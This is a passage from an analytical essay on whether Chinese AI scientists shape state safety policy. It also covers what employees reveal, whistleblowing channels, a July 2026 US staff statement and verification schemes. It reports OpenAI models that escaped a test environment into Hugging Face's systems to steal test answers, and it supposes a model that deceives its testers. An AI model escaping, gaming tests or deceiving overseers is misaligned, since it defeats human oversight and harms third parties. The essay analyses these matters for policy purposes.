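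The English and Chinese versions of the proposals it presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, differ in a similar way. In English, it asks countries to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, but in Chinese it asks only for early warning about such systems, with no mention of thresholds. The IDAIS statements, by contrast, are as strong in Chinese as in English.

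CnAISDA gave the government a body that could talk to foreign safety institutes, and the government did not have to restrict Chinese companies or choose one domestic institute over the others to get it. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at the state planning agency, publicly confirmed that several institutions had created CnAISDA "with the support of the government". In a notice, Tsinghua University describes it as "Representing China" in exchanges with foreign institutes.

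### What developers have to do

Chinese AI companies have many legal duties, but few concern the dangers described in the IDAIS statements. The 2023 rules on generative AI require safety evaluations, mainly to keep out politically sensitive content. Ethics rules from the same year come closer to addressing those dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reports that they require reviews of certain AI applications during research and development. The government completed the ethics rules at about the time of the first IDAIS meeting, too early for the Oxford statement to have prompted them.

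Chinese regulators can act quickly. They published a draft regulation on AI companions in December 2025, issued the final version in April and put it into force on 15 July 2026, two days before Xi's speech. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the final text was softer overall than the draft but stricter on protecting children.

Chinese policy on loss of control consists mostly of guidance. The second safety framework, which the Cyberspace Administration guided, is not binding, although the Carnegie Endowment thinks it may preview future standards. In the state newspaper article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) write that the State Council's guidelines on spreading AI through the economy call for monitoring and emergency response. A standards body has also published advice on responding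 to AI emergencies, but it refers only briefly to the most advanced systems, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The industry ministry's project for a new safety benchmark, which Chen (2026) describes in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, deals with data leaks and false answers.

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments drafted by an industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance. A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" but did not define those risks. Concordia AI counts five companies that joined the original seventeen, whereas AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says DeepSeek was missing from the second round. AI Frontiers also found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the separate international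 commitments that AI companies began signing in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the IDAIS red lines two months earlier, was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments.

This may change. In November 2026, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reported that officials were preparing standards and legislation covering AI from development to use, partly in case it escapes human control, but gave no timetable. Rules on development would be much closer to what the Oxford signers wanted than anything in force now.

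### Who said it first

If the scientists shaped policy, their proposals should have appeared before the official versions, ideally in words that officials would not have chosen on their own. The closest match is "always under human control". Xue's committee used the phrase in September 2021, Xi's initiative included it in October 2023, and Xi used it again in 2026. This suggests that a scientific adviser's wording can reach the top of the Party. But the phrase went through a government committee two years before the first IDAIS meeting, and the initiative came out at least eleven days before the Oxford statement.

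Chinese officials probably took their language about "risk warning" from their usual vocabulary for disasters, rather than from the scientists. The timing is consistent with influence. The scientists discussed warning thresholds in Venice in September 2024, and CnAISDA took up the idea in Paris. Two months later, the Politburo session called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". But China's ambassador had already asked the Security Council for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, in a passage that MIRI quotes. The Party also used similar language about biological hazards in 2024.

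Other IDAIS proposals are so unusual that finding them in Xi's speech would be much stronger evidence of influence. They include spending a third of research budgets on safety and making access to world markets depend on an international audit. The speech contains neither proposal and no mention of red lines or catastrophic risk.

Finding an unusual proposal from the statements in Chinese policy is stronger evidence of influence than finding a stock phrase. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the statements influence policy. If a stock phrase has an 80 per cent chance of turning up in policy when the statements matter and a 60 per cent chance when they don't, finding it raises the estimate only to 57 per cent. If an unusual proposal has a 20 per cent chance of turning up when the statements matter and a 1 per cent chance when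 they don't, finding it raises the estimate to 95 per cent, and failing to find it lowers the estimate only to 45 per cent. If five such proposals were all missing, and each was independent of the others, the estimate would fall to about 26 per cent.

The best evidence for the statements' influence is at a lower level than Xi's speeches. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement on deception in July 2025. The following February, the academy added deception and loss of control to its benchmark for testing models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The timing and the specific shared subject suggest influence. But the academy may have sent its people to Shanghai because it was already working on deception, or it may have been responding to evidence of deception that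 Western AI companies were publishing.

Red lines for dangers such as self-replication and deception also appear in risk guidelines that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI in July 2025. Researchers from the laboratory signed the statements in Venice and Shanghai. The laboratory published an evaluation of 18 large models against these red lines, but developers do not have to follow the guidelines.

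Officials have said little about where their ideas came from. The organisers reported that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but this does not show that anyone changed a policy. Huo came closer to naming a source in July 2025, when he praised a rule proposed by the Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, that safety should advance in step with capability. But Zhou had not signed the IDAIS statements. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the preface to the second safety framework attributes the update to technical breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including new reasoning models. Geopolitechs' commentary on the same framework, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, judged that many academic debates seemed to have little influence on policy.

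### Persuasion or diplomacy

Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, believe that Yao, Xue and the others are genuinely worried, and call CnAISDA a significant victory for them. They cite the Politburo session of April 2025 to suggest the group may also be influencing China's leaders. On this reading, the scientists took an idea that was marginal in China before 2023 and gave it an institution, a vocabulary and a place in official documents. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has also given them a platform. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, Zeng co-led a report warning of threats to "even human survival" for a forum that the administration organises.

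The other reading is that the government mainly wants the scientists to speak for China abroad. Even Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. Chinese officials had worried that other countries would make the rules without them, which gave China a reason to attend the British summit in 2023 whatever it thought about catastrophic risk. Xi's 2026 speech was also part of a diplomatic campaign. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai (China Daily, *Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026). Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places and criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security too far. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), think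 China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

Relations with the United States give China's government another reason to discuss AI safety. In May 2026 the two countries agreed to resume official talks on AI, which had stopped two years earlier. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Anthropic's Mythos model had put the subject back on their agenda. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to the AI talks with its approach to earlier climate talks with the United States, which were partly a way to stabilise the relationship.

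Diplomacy does not fully explain the statements, however. The Party's 2024 document and the Politburo sessions were addressed mainly to Chinese officials, and a government that wanted only to impress foreigners would have had less reason to raise the subject there. Xi also spoke of loss of control in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

China's own progress in AI may have influenced policy more than the scientists or diplomacy did. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that policy since 2017 has moved in cycles with the leadership's view of the country's technological and economic position. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group makes a similar argument about 2026 in DigiChina's forum. In Lu's account, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Once the models approached the frontier, a dangerous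 system could come from a Chinese laboratory, and foreign customers would want reassurance.

China's leaders probably became interested in AI safety for their own reasons, and the scientists had terms, tests and an organisation ready when they did. Deng's scientists similarly offered a programme to a leader who already favoured technology. The AI scientists' influence is easier to trace through committees and state institutes than through the joint statements. The statements may have helped indirectly, since an adviser whom Hinton and Bengio take seriously is more useful to a government that wants to be heard abroad.

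### Giving something up

No public evidence shows that Chinese AI scientists have ever persuaded the state to give up something it wanted, which would be a harder test of their influence. The closest examples are weak.

The government's final rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, were less restrictive than the draft and put development on an equal footing with security. Singer and colleagues attribute the change to the Party's desire for economic growth after the pandemic lockdowns. The change eased requirements on developers, whereas the IDAIS signers soon afterward asked for stricter ones.

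In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) links the agreement to official talks held that May. Scholars at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua had been discussing AI and national security with American think tanks for years, so they may have helped make the agreement possible. But there is no sign that Xi had wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The agreement also left both countries free to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear command systems, and Sun Chenghao, a scholar at the same centre, considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic.

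China's policy on open-weight models would be a good test of the statements' influence, because the government has a lot to lose by restricting these models. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, also in DigiChina's forum, describes their popularity as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The London signers wanted developers to delay the release of some of these models. But Fu, who signed three of the earlier statements, had disagreed with Bengio about open models in the February 2025 article announcing CnAISDA. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find.

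In July 2026 Xi again endorsed open source. New export controls on AI followed that autumn, and Concordia AI described them in a headline as "not the end of open weight". Tighter controls would not establish whether the statements had influenced policy either, because the government might be trying to stop its technology from leaking abroad, as Arcesati warned after Xi's speech. If a state laboratory postponed a model that the government wanted and published the safety advice behind the decision, that would be much better evidence.

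## What outsiders learn from people inside Chinese AI companies

Employees of Chinese AI companies know things that a professor who signs a joint statement may never hear, such as how a model behaved in pre-release tests and whether managers acted on the results. Some of what employees know reaches foreigners through company publications, remarks by named staff and, occasionally, anonymous accounts. None of the best-known examples exposed a danger that a company or the state was hiding.

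### Publications, remarks and an anonymous account

Companies publish some safety tests themselves. In its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek admitted that users could trick the model into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that further training could remove its safeguards. Because DeepSeek had released the model's weights, outsiders could check these findings and could also have discovered them without the paper.

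A company also chooses which tests to publish. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, but the rules do not cover changes developers make afterwards. Industry observers told Hajdari's outlet, Euronews, that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability. The government reviews therefore give officials some test results that foreigners do not see, but perhaps not the most important ones.

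In a *risk framework*, a company says in advance which test results would make it add safeguards or stop. AI Frontiers looked at the Seoul commitments and found that Chinese companies have been slow to publish these frameworks. Outsiders could hold a company to a published framework, but only its staff would know whether a model had crossed one of its limits.

Named staff mostly speak in general terms. Zhang Bo is a Tsinghua professor and the chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that his company gives him some incentive to stress the danger. He was talking about neural networks in general and deepfake fraud in particular, and he revealed nothing confidential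 that foreigners could check.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. In a blog post on 13 September 2026, he predicted that AI would probably match his work within a year. Irene Zhang translates parts of the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu raised the idea of slacking off, or even sabotaging the training of a model, but dismissed it because other companies' models would end his career anyway. Scientists who cannot leave can still withhold effort as a lesser form of exit, but Liu thought competition had made this pointless.

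Liu broke off a passage about communism because he feared the censors would block it. He directed his anger at American companies instead, and wrote that it would be as bad for Anthropic to control the most advanced AI as for Hitler to have got the atomic bomb first. Five days later the post was still online, and the state-owned outlet Yicai had covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek had neither supported him nor asked him to take it down. An employee in China can evidently despair in public about the AI race, at least while blaming foreigners for it. We can't tell from this case what would happen to an employee who described a failed safety test at DeepSeek.

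The closest thing to a leak concerned Huawei. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI compared the weights of Huawei's newly released Pangu Pro model with those of a model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* reports a correlation of 0.927, when similar comparisons usually give no more than 0.7. Huawei replied that it had referred to open-source work, which is common practice. In a long account on GitHub, an anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei made the more serious allegation that one team had repeatedly taken rivals' trained models, first Qwen and then DeepSeek-V3, and passed them off as its own. The author said this team had deliberately trained on dirty data to remove the traces of Qwen, while another team, with worse access to computing power, had struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's own chips.

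Anyone with both sets of weights could repeat HonestAGI's comparison, although a high correlation does not prove copying. Comparing the weights could not confirm that the author worked at Huawei or that anyone had tried to hide the evidence. Still, foreigners could test part of the account, which made it much more valuable than a bare accusation. The author was also not hostile to Huawei and hoped its chips would one day match Nvidia's.

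This was external reporting, since the author published information that Huawei had every reason to hide. But the information was about who deserved credit for a model, and Huawei's copying, if it happened, endangered nobody. The case suggests that staff at a large Chinese company will sometimes speak out publicly when they feel cheated. It is unknown whether they would do so because they feared what a model might do.

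### What Chinese researchers believe

Staff at Chinese AI companies may keep quiet about catastrophic risk because they are afraid or because they aren't worried about it. Surveys should help distinguish these reasons, but few cover the relevant staff.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risks. That figure covers all respondents, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think.

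The wording of survey questions matters greatly. A survey by the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of them put the probability at 5 per cent or more. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part because many of the questions took the existential threat for granted. A researcher can think there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud or unemployment, which are much more likely.

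The best-documented Chinese survey is of students. For *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do society more good than harm, and only 7.5 per cent disagreed. They ranked AI lowest among the possible causes of human extinction listed, yet about 85 per cent wanted it regulated. The longer version on the Alignment Forum compares these answers with a 2022 Ipsos poll, in which 78 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 35 per cent of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The students' optimism was therefore not unusual in China. Some of them may now work at DeepSeek or Alibaba, but they answered as students, before the reasoning models of 2025 and the security incidents of 2026.

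Respondents may also not say what they think. According to Logogram, savvy Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position. Most of the remarks that Logogram collects were made in Chinese for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not a show for foreigners. Even so, they can be hard to interpret. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, signed the 2023 pause letter but later said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He may have changed his mind, seen no conflict between the two positions, or noticed what the government preferred.

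The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* suggests that officials who promote AI as an economic engine may be silencing pessimists. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have likened taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to those of the Luddites. Such pressure would lead a cautious respondent to exaggerate AI's benefits. Its effect on answers about loss of control is less clear, because Xi himself has warned of that risk. A Chinese engineer can probably agree quite safely that AI in general might escape human control, but would take a far greater risk by telling a stranger that their own company had built a dangerous model.

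Researchers can partly remedy this with a *list experiment*. They show half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, without asking which. The other half see the same four and a sensitive fifth. If the second group's average is higher by 0.2, about 20 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has admitted to it. This method makes the estimate less precise. With a sample as large as Corvino and Li's, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be some 12 percentage points either way. Researchers could find out that a third of Chinese engineers privately feared their employer's models, but they couldn't distinguish 3 per cent from none.

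### Whom an employee can tell

Worried employees usually try a manager first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites figures from the American financial regulator, which pays informants. In 2021 about 75 per cent of those who received an award had already raised the matter inside their company. Award recipients may not be typical, since their information proved useful, but the figures suggest that people often leak after trying and failing to resolve a concern internally.

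The Future of Life Institute compared companies' whistleblowing arrangements in the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Of the seven companies it rated, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute called on the others to do the same. On this measure, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu did no worse than Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But a company may have a good policy without publishing it, or publish one that nobody uses, so outsiders can learn from the comparison how much information about the channels is public, but little about how well they work.

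The larger difference lies outside the companies. American employees can go to a regulator, a member of Congress or a newspaper. A bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025 proposed a right to reinstatement and double back pay for AI staff whose employer retaliated against them for doing so or for complaining internally. Chinese employees can go to their company's Party committee or to a ministry, which may be effective but keeps the information inside the state. Chinese secrecy law and limits on foreign travel make it harder and riskier to tell anyone else.

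### The American staff statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

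The first day's list had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on GitHub, includes 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. A few signers were outside the United States. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions staff of Inherent, a London laboratory, and one anonymous signer worked at Mistral in France. Nobody on the first day's list gave a Chinese company as their employer.

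Most of the signers were hardly dissenting. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and about three quarters of the signers worked for one of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. The Meta signers took more of a risk, since on the same day their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was full of "doom". Yet nearly a quarter of all signers withheld their names, even in a country with a free press and mostly with their employers' approval. A similar list in China would probably have far fewer signers, or far fewer who gave their names.

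The statement disclosed no secrets, but 70 signers added comments, and some described conditions at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that Claude, the company's model, was doing more of the work each month and that he did not know where this would stop. His colleague Jeremy Hadfield wrote that he had seen the pace put pressure on laboratories "to cut corners on safety". Outsiders cannot check these remarks, and neither man gave an example of this, but the remarks are franker about an employer than anything Liu wrote about DeepSeek.

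Several signers wanted above all to show their colleagues that they were not alone. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various laboratories could see that the others also wanted to slow down. This applies Kuran's argument about hidden opinions across a border. Chinese employees could at least see the American signers' views. *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制* (吕, 2026) reported the statement on Yicai's website the next morning, including its warning that AI might develop faster than people can understand or control.

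No group of employees at Chinese companies appears to have responded with its own statement. Some individuals have signed international appeals. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, for example, signed the 2024 Beijing statement that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. The absence of employees at Chinese companies from the July list is little evidence of their opinions, because a Chinese employee who signed it would have been petitioning the American government.

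The politics soon became less favourable. On 12 September, Amodei argued in an essay that the leading laboratories had to slow down. Two days later, Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had rebuked him for also urging the United States to hold back Chinese AI. An investigation by the state newspaper Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), concluded that the American executives wanted to keep dominating the market. After that, a Chinese engineer who called for a slowdown risked seeming to side with Anthropic against China.

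Senior advisers still had some room to voice concerns. In December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) described a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" but accepted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, a danger close to the one he had written about in 2021. In July, the economist Christian Catalini had asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. A public commitment from Chinese engineers would have partly answered him, but the American signers had none to cite.

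### What verification proposals expect of insiders

People who design AI agreements know they cannot count on volunteers. An appendix to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, examines two ways of getting information from a company's staff, both summarised by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The first is for foreign inspectors to interview employees. The inspected state can decide who is available and influence what they are willing to say, and it is unlikely to permit interviews that might expose military secrets. Interviews are therefore likely to be useful mainly when little is at stake and nobody is trying hard to cheat, according to the report.

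In the second, selected employees can report violations from a secure and neutral place, much like the building that Baker and colleagues proposed. This arrangement has the same weakness, and the state can also intimidate the employees. The report concludes that such programmes are of limited use in national security, where a government would be most tempted to cheat.

*Article X* of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let anyone with material information report hidden chips, undeclared data centres, forbidden research or false declarations to an international agency. Employees, suppliers and public officials could all report, anonymously if they wished, and non-disclosure agreements would not bind them. The treaty includes the same promises of asylum and protection from retaliation as the draft by Scher and colleagues.

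A credible report could lead to an inspection if a majority of the agency's executive council approved it. The state would then have 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials would watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, the number the Americans wanted for a complete test ban in the early 1960s before they lowered their demand.

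These rules suit data centres better than test results. A company would struggle to empty a large data centre in 24 hours with foreign officials at the gate, but someone could delete a test result in seconds. An informant who reported the result would have to bring a copy, and the inspectors would have to decide whether it was genuine. Fewer people might also know about the result. Builders, electricians and chip suppliers all know about a data centre, so Melman's argument works well there. If each of 300 insiders had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the agency would almost certainly hear. But perhaps ten people would know that a model had deceived its testers and that a manager had suppressed the finding. If each of them had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone did would be about 10 per cent. To raise that to 50 per cent, each would need about a 7 per cent chance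 of reporting.

### If nobody inside reports

Foreign governments would then depend on what they can observe for themselves. Monitoring chips and data centres may show how much computing power a company uses. Anyone can also test models whose weights are public, including many of the leading Chinese models.

| What a company might hide | Monitoring of chips and data centres | Tests of published weights | A willing insider |
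|---|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | Could reveal it | Only after release | Could reveal it |
| A model copied from a rival | No | Could suggest it, as with Pangu | Could explain who did it |
| A dangerous ability in a released model | No | Could reveal it | Could say whether the company knew |
| The same ability in an unreleased model | No | No | Could reveal it |
| A warning that managers ignored | No | No | Could reveal it |

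Published weights are the closest equivalent in AI to the fallout from nuclear tests that foreign aircraft once collected, because they let any rival examine the model itself. Chinese companies' releases have therefore reduced the need for informants inside those companies. This benefit would shrink if the companies kept their best models private or used them only to build the next ones, and it would shrink further if new export controls led to fewer releases.

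Accidents can also leave traces outside the company. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face would have had nothing to detect if OpenAI's models had stayed within the company's own network.

After a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents, though by December it was unclear whether it was working. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting and said the two countries first had to agree on what counts as an accident. Xue Lan warned at the same forum that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross its limits. Governments can report only the incidents they know about, and a company that catches a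 model escaping has good commercial reasons to describe the incident as a successful test.
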